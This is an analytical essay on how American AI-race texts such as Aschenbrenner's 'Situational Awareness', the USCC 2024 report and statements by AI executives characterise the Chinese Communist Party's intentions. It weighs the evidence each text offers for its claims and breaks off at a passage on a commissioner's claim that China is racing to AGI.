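# How Western essays and commission reports urging an AI race describe the Chinese Communist Party's intentions

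## Which texts urged the United States to race China on AI, and how can their claims be checked?

Between June 2024 and March 2025, several American AI executives, a former OpenAI employee and a commission of the US Congress published arguments that the United States must reach advanced artificial intelligence before China. They variously asked for tighter limits on chip sales, more federal money, fewer state laws and a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Most also made claims, at length or in passing, about what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) wants.

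Race advocacy means writing that urges the United States to speed up AI development, or to widen its lead, because China would otherwise get ahead. "Beijing" means the leadership of the Party and of the state it directs, not Chinese companies or the Chinese public. Race advocates sometimes make this distinction themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he did not see the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an adversary, but worried that its researchers are "beholden to an authoritarian government".

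### What the race is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Sources draw the line between them differently. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described AGI as technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), in its chapter on *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, described AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The difference matters when checking whether Beijing is racing to AGI, because a government could plausibly want human-level AI and have no plan to build superintelligence.

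Some advocates define winning the race by how widely American technology is used, not by AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This goal is usually called diffusion, the spread of AI through industry, services and government, as distinct from building the most capable model.

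Authors who do treat AGI as a finish line also rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning. AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. Progress then depends mainly on how good those systems are, so even a small lead grows. The leader also uses the systems to develop weapons, and at some point can disable everyone else's defences with little loss to itself. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives the example of the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat a very large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable military advantage.

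### Why Beijing's intentions matter to the argument

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. Engineers and military analysts can debate feasibility and strategic advantage without knowing anything about China, but judging whether Beijing is racing, and what it would do if it won, requires evidence about Beijing.

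If Beijing will race whatever Washington does, restraint looks foolish, because an American pause would give Beijing time to catch up and get nothing in return. If Beijing would accept limits that Washington also accepted, a deal is possible, and an American sprint could wreck it by giving Beijing a reason to sprint too. If Beijing isn't racing to AGI at all, much of the urgency disappears.

A claim about Chinese intentions, even one made in passing, can lead some readers to accept a policy before anyone has argued for it. But Amadori and colleagues point out that the case for winning assumes the winner can keep a superintelligence under control, and a person who doubts that has a reason to oppose the race whatever Beijing wants.

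### Where the alarm came from

American worry about Chinese AI took hold before these essays, in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's history reports that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

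Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They called China an AI peer in many areas and made a claim about its intent, which HSToday quoted: "China is determined to surpass us in AI leadership." They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. (Export controls are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make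 them, to China.) *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, an article in The Nation, objected that the plan would shut down academic exchange with China and take money from medical research and climate work.

The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, and ChatGPT came out a month later. According to Transformer, the belief then spread among US officials that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. A general contest for leadership, with no obvious end, became a race to reach AGI first.

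### The seven texts

In his op-ed, Altman presented a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI future and wrote, "There is no third option". Ma (2024) quoted the op-ed at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits of AI for medicine and poverty, with only a short passage on rival states. The USCC, which Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security, published its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November. The AGI programme was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk noted. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies AI data and services to AI companies and the Pentagon, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. Albergotti (2025) reported on it in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* the morning it ran. The advertisement directed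 readers to a longer letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*. The last text is OpenAI's submission to the White House science office, which was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan.

| Date | Text | Author and role | Audience | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence | The AI industry and Washington | Secure the labs against theft, build computing clusters in the US, keep a lead of about two years |
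| 25 July 2024 | Op-ed in *The Washington Post* | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Newspaper readers and policymakers | A US-led coalition with better security, more infrastructure, and rules on exports and investment |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | General readers | An "entente" of democracies that scales AI quickly and blocks adversaries' access to chips |
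| 19 November 2024 | USCC annual report | A commission of the US Congress | Congress | A "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI |
| 21 January 2025 | Advertisement and Scale AI letter | Alexandr Wang, founder and chief executive of Scale AI | President Trump, congressional and technology leaders | Redirect federal AI spending and exceed China's |
| January 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Dario Amodei | General readers and policymakers | Well-enforced export controls on chips |
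| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI submission | OpenAI | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Federal protection from state AI laws, among other policies favouring US companies |

The last column involves some judgement, because Altman listed four steps, Wang listed five, and OpenAI's submission ranges from data centres to copyright. For OpenAI, the table follows Fortune (2025), which led its report with the request for protection from state bills. Several authors stood to gain commercially from what they proposed.

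Nearly all of these texts are American. US companies, a US commission and a former employee of a US company wrote them, mostly for readers in Washington. They are therefore a poor guide to opinion in London, Brussels or Tokyo, and "Western" is a loose label for them. Similar texts kept appearing after March 2025. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A day later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down.

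### Three portrayals of Beijing

Three descriptions of the Party's character recur in race advocacy.

One claim is that Beijing seeks dominance, though the texts mean different things by this. The USCC wrote that China is "seeking to dominate emerging technology industries", which is a claim about markets and the leverage they bring. OpenAI told the White House that the Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", a claim about rank that nearly repeats a sentence the NSCAI wrote four years earlier. Aschenbrenner called the CCP "a regime that explicitly seeks a China-centric world order". Evidence for the USCC's claim, such as a subsidy for battery makers, does very little to support Aschenbrenner's.

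Another claim, more often implied than stated in these texts, is that Beijing is indifferent to safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that if the Chinese are willing to apply less caution than the Americans, they could move through the most dangerous phase faster.

These texts also portray Beijing as a government that cannot be trusted in an agreement. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty "fanciful" because it would be too easy for a country to break out, leaving the agreement secretly or suddenly to gain a lead before the other side could respond. His reasoning applies to any government in a tight race, including Washington, so his argument is about treaties as well as Beijing. Amodei did foresee a bargain with rival states, but only once the democracies' coalition had isolated them and left them better off accepting its terms.

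### Five things a claim can rest on

The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter accused the USCC of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". To test such a charge fairly, a reader has to know which of five kinds of support an author is offering, since each fails in a different way. The examples below are invented, as is the claim they all concern, that Beijing intends to own the world's largest AI data centre by 2029.

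- A cited document: "A State Council notice orders the provinces to build it by 2029." A reader can find the notice, check that the wording matches, and ask whether the body that issued it has the money and authority to carry it out.
- Past conduct: "Beijing set out to build the world's largest high-speed rail network and did, and it will do the same here." The history may be accurate and the comparison still weak.
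- Strategic incentives: "The largest data centre brings the largest advantage, so Beijing must want it." This needs no Chinese source. It also holds for any large state, and so says nothing particular about the Party.
- A planning assumption: "Nobody knows whether Beijing wants it, but Washington should prepare as if it does." This is a statement about American policy. The test is what it costs to be wrong in either direction.
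- Nothing stated: "Beijing is determined to own it."

The texts mix these kinds of claims. In one chapter, Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, lists its past conduct, argues from incentives and recommends a planning assumption.

A claim without a source may still be true, but readers have to check it themselves. Op-eds and newspaper advertisements seldom carry references, some officials know things they cannot publish, and some facts are so familiar that nobody bothers to source them. OpenAI cites nothing for the phrase "determined to overtake us by 2030", but the 2017 plan does set a goal for that year. The goal is to become a world leader, which OpenAI interprets as a determination to overtake the United States. Wang's letter is harder to check. He wrote, without a source, that China's government outspends the American one "by about 10 times" on putting AI to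 use. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Both figures could be right if he was counting different things, but he does not say what he was counting.

A citation does not make a claim true, and this applies to the critics too. A Transformer article argues that China is not racing to AGI, partly because the country's AI+ Initiative, a national blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI. The document is public, so anyone can check this. It is decent evidence of what Beijing tells its own ministries to do, but much weaker evidence about a programme that Beijing would want to keep secret.

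## What does "Situational Awareness" say about the Party's intentions?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes his case about China mainly in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. Most of the chapter is about what a country could do with superintelligence and whether China could build it. Only a handful of sentences are about what the Party wants, and he hedges several of them.

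### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner starts with the military power that superintelligence would give a country. He pictures superintelligence as the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who could do a century of weapons research in less than a decade. He thinks the resulting weapons would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A country with a lead of a couple of years could then disarm a nuclear rival without heavy losses. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI systems improve very quickly once they start doing AI research.

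In June 2024 he rated the best Chinese models roughly equal to those of second-tier American labs, but he saw two ways for China to catch up.

"Situational Awareness" describes outbuilding the United States as one way China could compete in AI. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay, estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes on that process, gave a third to half as much computing for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. He considered this a nuisance, because manufacturing the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He acknowledged that analysts disputed how many such chips SMIC could produce. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, with the largest planned cluster needing about 100 gigawatts, and noted that China had added about as much generating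 capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

The other way was theft. He credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress and thought the American lead in them might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal the key ideas, which he believed a person could explain in an hour's phone call. China could also copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. He predicted that unless the labs greatly tightened their security, they would leak the crucial breakthroughs to the Party within 12 to 24 months.

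"Situational Awareness" also argues that a dictatorship with superintelligence, unlike every past dictatorship, might never end. Its ruler could staff the police and army with robots that never refuse an order and use AI lie detectors to find the disloyal, which would make coups and revolts impossible.

"Situational Awareness" concludes that the United States and its allies must win the AI race by a comfortable margin, because they could slow down at the dangerous moments with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. It expects any early treaty to fail because one side would break it and race ahead, and it recommends offering China a deal only once an American victory is certain.

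Every step of Aschenbrenner's argument would read the same with another large, technically able dictatorship in China's place. The argument is specifically about the Party only where he claims that the Party would try to build superintelligence and would misuse it.

### Would the Party try?

"Situational Awareness" changes its wording on the Party's pursuit of AGI within a page or so. "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", it says, Americans should expect extraordinary efforts to compete. A little later it says they need to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", and the next sentence predicts that, as AI advances, "the CCP will take note". The conditional, the planning assumption and the prediction need very different amounts of evidence, and a hurried reader will probably remember the prediction.

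The conditional also implies that in June 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think the Party was racing, because he thought it still had to wake up to AGI. He makes the same point when he writes that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had.

Aschenbrenner bases the prediction on incentives. He expects soaring AI revenue, trillion-dollar computing clusters and the first automated software engineers to alert Washington to the stakes, and he expects Beijing to react the same way. He says he could be wrong if the Chinese government is incompetent, or if it decides that AI threatens the Party and stifles the technology with regulation. He does not discuss the possibility that the government understands AI well and decides to spend its money on something else.

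In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, the political writer Hanania finds only this reasoning behind the expectation of a full Chinese effort, and he thinks it assumes that Chinese officials see the world as Aschenbrenner does. He offers biotechnology as a counterexample. Some Western supporters of genetic enhancement predicted that a pragmatic China, free of Christian scruples, would rush ahead with it. But China is stricter than the United States, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years for creating the first gene-edited babies. Hanania's explanation is that officials often copy their peers abroad instead of calculating what would bring the most power.

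The example shows that a strategic incentive doesn't guarantee a Chinese programme, but it shows little about AI. Hanania wrote that he had seen little evidence of China treating AI primarily as a national security issue, but he gave no sign of having looked at Chinese documents. The State Council's plan had set a goal of world leadership in AI seven years earlier, in 2017.

### What would the Party do with it?

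Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that a Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. He then reminds readers of the Party's record. The table below separates what each item in that record shows about rule at home from what it shows about aims abroad. The judgements in the last two columns are not his.

| Item on his list | Evidence about rule at home | Evidence about aims abroad |
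|---|---|---|
| "Continued worship" of Mao, whose victims he puts at 40 to 80 million | Some, mostly historical | Very little |
| A million Uyghurs in camps | Strong | None directly |
| The crushing of a free Hong Kong | Strong | Some, because China had promised Britain that the city would keep its freedoms |
| Mass surveillance and censorship | Strong | Very little |
| Police pressure on the families of people who protest overseas | Strong | Some, though the targets are Chinese families and not foreign governments |
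| Xi Jinping as "dictator-for-life" | Strong | Indirect: fewer people could stop a reckless decision |
| The aim of taking a "free neighboring nation", meaning Taiwan, by force | Little | Strong for Taiwan, weak for anywhere else |
| A "China-centric world order" | None | Strong if he could document it |

None of the chapter's 14 numbered notes documents an item on this list. The first nine deal with Chinese models, chips and algorithms, including the price of a Huawei card in yuan. The other five cover topics such as arms control and the risk of nuclear war. The chapter puts the death toll under Mao in quotation marks, but the sentence does not name the source.

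The domestic items hold up well. Estimates of the deaths from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign of 1958 to 1962, run from 15 to 55 million, so a total of 40 to 80 million for his whole rule is plausible. On Xinjiang, ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* gives the same figure as Aschenbrenner, an outside estimate of one million detained out of 11 million Uyghurs. The National Intelligence Council (2024), which produces assessments for the US government, said that American agencies do not know how many people the authorities have detained there, and that China refuses to give a number.

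China's surveillance record is the best support for the argument in "Situational Awareness". Human Rights Watch describes Xinjiang's public monitoring system as the most intrusive the world has known, and judges that Beijing relies on technology for repression more than any other government. A government that built this system with cameras and phone trackers would very likely use better tools if it had them. This is good evidence for the part of the essay's argument about permanent dictatorship inside China.

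Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, and its official line is that it prefers peaceful unification but will not rule out force. That threat is serious, and a war over Taiwan could draw in the United States, but it is weak evidence that Beijing wants to rule countries it does not claim.

"Explicitly seeks a China-centric world order" is the broadest item on the list and the hardest to accept as written, because of the word "explicitly". The US National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) quotes an analyst who thinks Beijing's assumptions about the outside world have become more confrontational. The analyst's evidence is that in 2022 Xi dropped a phrase about "a period of strategic opportunity" that had appeared in Party congress reports for 20 years. The same analyst says the Party's caution keeps it from being public and explicit. Analysts would not have to read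 meaning into a missing phrase if the Party had announced its programme. Aschenbrenner could be right about the aim but wrong that the Party declares it.

### From repression at home to conquest abroad

Most of the list concerns the treatment of Chinese citizens, so Aschenbrenner needs a reason to think that a government that represses its own people would also dominate others. He gives one sentence: "the history of dictators of their ilk is not pretty". But history is mixed on this. Hitler murdered his own citizens and invaded his neighbours, while Franco killed a great many Spaniards and conquered no other country. Aschenbrenner leaves out China's use of force abroad, which would have been more relevant than most of the list. China fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It hasn't fought a full-scale war since, but it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea.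 That record would support a warning to China's neighbours better than a warning about world conquest.

A forum post, *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, suggests that Aschenbrenner is crudely treating the Party as a second Soviet Union. Its author believes that Beijing cares about its own security, the ethnic Chinese people and Chinese territory, and has no interest in global domination beyond places like Taiwan, except to avoid being threatened. The author admits to not being an expert, and both this view and Aschenbrenner's are impressions.

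Aschenbrenner makes a better argument a few paragraphs earlier. He writes that superintelligence would let whoever holds it crush dissent and impose a grand plan on humanity, and that anyone would find that temptation hard to resist. He says he trusts democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants institutions that can correct mistakes. In this argument, the Party's present aims hardly matter. The danger is unlimited power in a system that cannot remove a bad leader, and the Party's repression at home is good evidence that China has such a system. But the temptation applies to Americans too, so the case for an American victory depends on whether courts, elections and Congress could still restrain a US government that had superintelligence.

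"Situational Awareness" proposes offering China a deal after an American victory, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of conquest. China would accept rules against proliferation in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. This would leave in place nearly everything on the essay's list. The deal also assumes that the Party is a calculating government that would settle for keeping power at home once it saw that it could not win.

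Aschenbrenner says in a note that if a rival's superintelligence could wipe out a country's nuclear forces, any government that had fallen behind would have a reason to attack the leader's computing clusters while it still could. Washington therefore could not tell from a Chinese crash programme, or even an attack, whether the Party wanted to rule the world or was afraid of being at America's mercy. The difference would matter because reassurance might calm a frightened government but would only help an ambitious one.

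### Is it reasonable to assume the worst?

There is a good case for judging the Party by its conduct, as Aschenbrenner does. Conduct is public, while leaders can hide their intentions or change their minds, and new leaders bring new ones. The mass detentions in Xinjiang show what the government will do when nobody can stop it, and a planner would be foolish to ignore them. If Washington prepares for a Chinese effort that never comes, it wastes money, but if it fails to prepare for one that does come, the loss may be permanent. Aschenbrenner also admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions, which makes him more candid than writers who simply assert them.

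This defence works when the precaution is cheap and does not provoke the effort it guards against. Better security at the labs meets both conditions, and even Hanania thinks the labs should quietly protect their secrets in case China does try. The same assumption gives much less support to a national crash programme, which is expensive and would certainly be noticed by Beijing.

Kannegieter argued in *Lawfare* that leaders who believe the contest is existential and will be over in a few years could rationalise almost anything, as American leaders did when the domino theory took them into Vietnam and into support for coups in Latin America. His main argument, which later evidence has weakened, is that AGI will take longer than Aschenbrenner thinks because of hallucinations, scarce data and models that cannot reason. He accepts that the world is unprepared for AGI. His warning about leaders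 is a reason to demand good evidence about Beijing, but he does not examine the claims about the Party.

A deeper objection comes from securitisation theory, a branch of international relations. It holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. It matters whose survival is at stake. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied dangers that threatened everyone, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In his 2023 doctoral thesis he found that efforts to protect humanity as a whole tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as a contest for national survival.

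The objection to Aschenbrenner's essay is that sentences such as "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win" not only describe a race but also encourage officials to see China, rather than the technology, as the main danger. That makes cooperation look naive and a Chinese effort more likely. Hanania reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this to Aschenbrenner, asking whether the essay might alert Beijing. Aschenbrenner conceded that it was a hard trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania answers that Xi doesn't need to read the essay, because if American policymakers absorb it, China will start to think the same way.

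The harm described in the objection is real, but it can't settle whether the threat exists. If the Party were going to race anyway, Aschenbrenner would be right to call it a threat, whatever the side effects. He also worries repeatedly about humanity destroying itself, and he wants a lead partly to have time for safety work. The weak point is his belief that a government convinced it is fighting for survival would later agree to use that lead to proceed cautiously.

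Washington has not done what Aschenbrenner expected either. The financial blogger Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 the government had not taken over the labs, Congress had not voted trillions for the project, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. An executive order of November 2025 did use the language of the Manhattan Project to put national laboratories to work on AI for science. It is hard to say how much of that language came from Aschenbrenner, since talk of an AI race was common in Washington before he wrote.

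### How his claims about China have fared

Harris (2026) graded the essay's predictions in *How did Leopold do*, written that spring. He had the AI model Claude do the analysis and another model, Gemini, check it for errors, so the result is a machine's reading of web sources with light human direction. The analysis credited Aschenbrenner with being right on most of his specifics about China, including 7-nanometre chips, electricity, espionage and the Party recognising AI's importance. It marked him down because Chinese labs had innovated on their own and open-source models, which anyone can download and run, had stayed close to the frontier.

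Some of that credit is too generous. A commenter called huw objected that China had not mounted a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal model weights or algorithms. Harris posted a reply in which the model cited Linwei Ding, whom an American court convicted in January 2026 of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips. But Ding's theft came before the essay, and one of Aschenbrenner's notes mentions a recently indicted Chinese national at Google. Another commenter told huw that the public might not have the evidence yet, which is fair. The 24 months Aschenbrenner allowed for the great leak ran out in June 2026.

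Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that American know-how would spread to China but was wrong about how. The Chinese company DeepSeek got close to the frontier by studying published papers and working out how American systems operated, while spending far less than its American rivals. Harris's thread also records allegations that Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models. Tighter security against spies would have stopped little of this.

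Another review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), says the essay's clearest miss was its prediction that open-source models would fade, and that this miss matters for the geopolitical argument. It also bears on the Party's intentions, because a government preparing a secret dash for a decisive advantage would presumably not let its leading companies publish their best models for anyone to use, although it might like the influence that popular free models bring.

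Chinese chip policy is better evidence of the Party's intentions than any of these grades. Dubach reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent charge on the revenue. A government in an all-out race for computing power would probably buy as many as it could. JoshYou, a commenter on Harris's post who said he didn't have full spending figures, wrote that Beijing was instead discouraging and delaying the imports, apparently to protect Huawei. He saw little or no sign of a Chinese push to scale up AI as fast as possible. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to stop depending on American chips. That would suit a government preparing for a long contest, but not one trying to reach superintelligence by 2027.

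## What evidence did the US-China commission offer for an AGI race?

Aschenbrenner was one former employee writing on his own account. The USCC, the congressional commission that made a similar demand five months later, had much more to draw on. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, it has a staff of professional analysts, and it can call witnesses and receive classified briefings. It can only advise Congress. The summary volume, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), records six public hearings that year, 59 expert witnesses and a vote by all 12 commissioners to approve the full report. The commission was therefore well placed to set out any public evidence that Beijing was racing to AGI.

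### What the commission asked for

The commissioners listed the AGI programme first among their ten most important recommendations. They want it "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. This looks more like a very large procurement programme than the original Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran in secret at purpose-built sites.

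The proposal's definition of AGI is inconsistent. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then says they would surpass the sharpest minds. A machine that matched an average person at everything would meet the first criterion but not the second. Congress could therefore fund the programme for years without knowing whether it had succeeded, and a reader cannot tell which kind of Chinese programme would count as a rival.

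In the recommendation, the commissioners use "racing" to describe what they want the United States to do, and they never say that China is racing to AGI. Any evidence about Beijing has to come from the analysis behind the recommendation, in Chapter 3 of the full report, which covers AI along with quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

### What the commission cites about Beijing's aims

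Chapter 3 has 626 endnotes, many of which cite good sources, including Xi Jinping's speeches, State Council plans and Chinese military journals. But the boldest claims about what Beijing wants tend to have the weakest citations. The table lists the main claims about Beijing's aims that are relevant to AI and what the USCC cites for each.

| Statement about Beijing | What the note cites | Kind of support |
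|---|---|---|
| It hopes that leadership in technology will make China powerful, self-sufficient and safe from "containment" | A 2022 article by Xi in the Party journal *Qiushi* and a state news report of a 2023 meeting | Chinese documents |
| It seeks to dominate emerging technology industries, for growth and for leverage over other countries | No note | Nothing stated |
| Xi favours technologies that he thinks can carry China to dominance this century by leapfrogging the United States | No note | Nothing stated |
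| It hopes to eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power | Two essays from American think tanks | Outside interpretation |
| It aims to be a leader in AI by 2030 | The State Council's 2017 plan and an essay by an investor | Chinese document |
| It will spread digital technology through traditional industry under the "AI+" initiative | A think-tank article and a Hong Kong newspaper | Secondary reports |
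| It seeks advanced generative models in order to outcompete the United States | Press and think-tank reports, mostly about companies | Inference from what companies do |
| It will make AI a core part of its military strategy | The Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military and hearing testimony | US officials and expert testimony |

The sentence about dominating emerging industries has no note, but it opens a passage on Chinese industrial policy, and the pages that follow document much of what it claims. For instance, Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for Chinese products' share of the home market, including 80 per cent for electric vehicles and batteries and 40 per cent for mobile phone chips. Those targets are still some way short of world dominance. The commissioners have figures showing that Chinese battery makers went on to dominate world production, but they have no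 equivalent figures for AI.

The claim that China hopes to eclipse the United States is the broadest statement of intent in the chapter, and the sourcing gets weaker as the claims leading up to it get larger. The commissioners begin with "new quality productive forces", a slogan of Xi's that the national legislature made its top policy priority in March 2024. For this they cite the communiqué of a Party meeting that adopted the slogan in July. They then interpret the slogan as a sign of a push for competitiveness in fields such as AI and clean energy, to secure growth and economic leverage. For this they cite an analysis by Arthur Kroeber, who writes on the Chinese economy, and a Chinese ministry's notice on "future industries". Finally, they write that "China hopes to eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power", citing Kroeber again and an essay by Jake Sullivan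 and Hal Brands called "China Has Two Paths To Global Domination".

Sullivan, who later became President Biden's national security adviser, and Brands published their essay in May 2020, almost four years before the legislature took up the slogan, so it cannot be evidence of what the slogan means. Both men know the subject, and their view of Chinese ambition may well be right, but the note cites the judgement of two Americans, not a Chinese statement of the aim.

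The passage that comes closest to addressing AGI is a short box on how the two countries "vie for AI supremacy". It starts in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go. The commissioners write that Chinese commentators call this the country's "Sputnik moment", and cite one of them, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China. The State Council's plan followed two months later. The commissioners cite it directly and carefully paraphrase its aim as making China "a leader" in AI by 2030. The box then describes the surprise in China at ChatGPT in late 2022, citing a *New York Times* article, and Premier Li Qiang's announcement of the AI+ initiative in 2024. It ends with Chinese investment in AI and the aim of leapfrogging the United States militarily, citing testimony and research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology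 (CSET), a Washington think tank.

That is a fair short history of Chinese AI policy. It shows a government that took AI seriously early, wanted to lead and was shaken when Americans got ahead. But all of it would also be true of a government that wanted better factories, a larger software industry and smarter drones, and had no interest in AGI.

A later heading in the chapter reads "China Seeks to Create Advanced Generative AI Models to Outcompete the United States". The text below it is mainly about Chinese companies. About 50 of them were building AI models in June 2024, and the commissioners write that these firms were making a concerted effort to match American ones. The 12 notes cite newspapers, trade websites and research institutes, but no Chinese government documents. Nearly every report cited is about a product launch or compares one company's model with another's. Baidu, Alibaba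 and Zhipu wanted to catch up with OpenAI for obvious commercial reasons. The heading attributes to "China" an aim that the sources attribute to businesses, though Beijing may have shared that aim and has many ways of steering Chinese companies.

The military section has better support, but it concerns much narrower kinds of AI. The main evidence is a CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to involve AI directly. Autonomous vehicles made up 38 per cent of the 119, intelligence and surveillance 17 per cent, and maintenance and logistics 16 per cent. Only five contracts were for command and control. CSET found that the American military was buying AI for similar uses. The commissioners warn that the data are old, unclassified and from before ChatGPT, but they should have been as cautious elsewhere. The contracts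 are good evidence that the Chinese military wants AI for war, but they provide almost no evidence about AGI.

### Evidence in the chapter that points the other way

Some of the commission's own material seems to conflict with the idea that China is racing to AGI. Chinese regulators require a company that offers a chatbot to test it on between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. The company must also submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the chatbot will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The commissioners conclude that such rules risk holding back China's AI ambitions. A government that put AGI above everything else would presumably loosen them, though they cover services for the public and would not apply to a secret state laboratory.

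The figures on computing power are also modest. In October 2023 several government departments set a target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, up from 197, which is growth of about half in two years. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) By June 2024 the government had put roughly $6.2 billion into its largest data-centre scheme, which moves computing work to western provinces with cheap power, and companies and other sources had added more than $28 billion. These sums are large, but the scheme is partly a regional development policy, and its main operators are three state-owned telephone companies. The commissioners also quote two analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought Chinese technology companies were largely unable to buy advanced chips on the American scale.

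The chapter's strongest evidence for a race is China's spending on chips. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, estimated that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and in May 2024 a state-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion. China clearly wants to stop depending on foreign chips, but the spending began long before large language models, and much of the new capacity is for older kinds of chips used in cars, appliances and industrial machines.

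The Party may also have reasons to be wary of very capable AI. The commissioners describe its tight political control over nuclear and cyber weapons and suggest that officers may hesitate to defer to a machine. They cite Yang Zi, a doctoral researcher in Singapore, who argues that Xi's personal preferences would probably override an AI system's advice in a crisis. This is a point about military decisions, and it is weak evidence that the Party would refuse AGI. Still, it is one of the few passages in the chapter about how Chinese leaders might feel about handing judgement to machines.

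### Helberg's claim

When the commission released its report, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. The report itself does not make the claim about China. Garrison Lovely quoted Helberg the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and searched the report for evidence of such a race.

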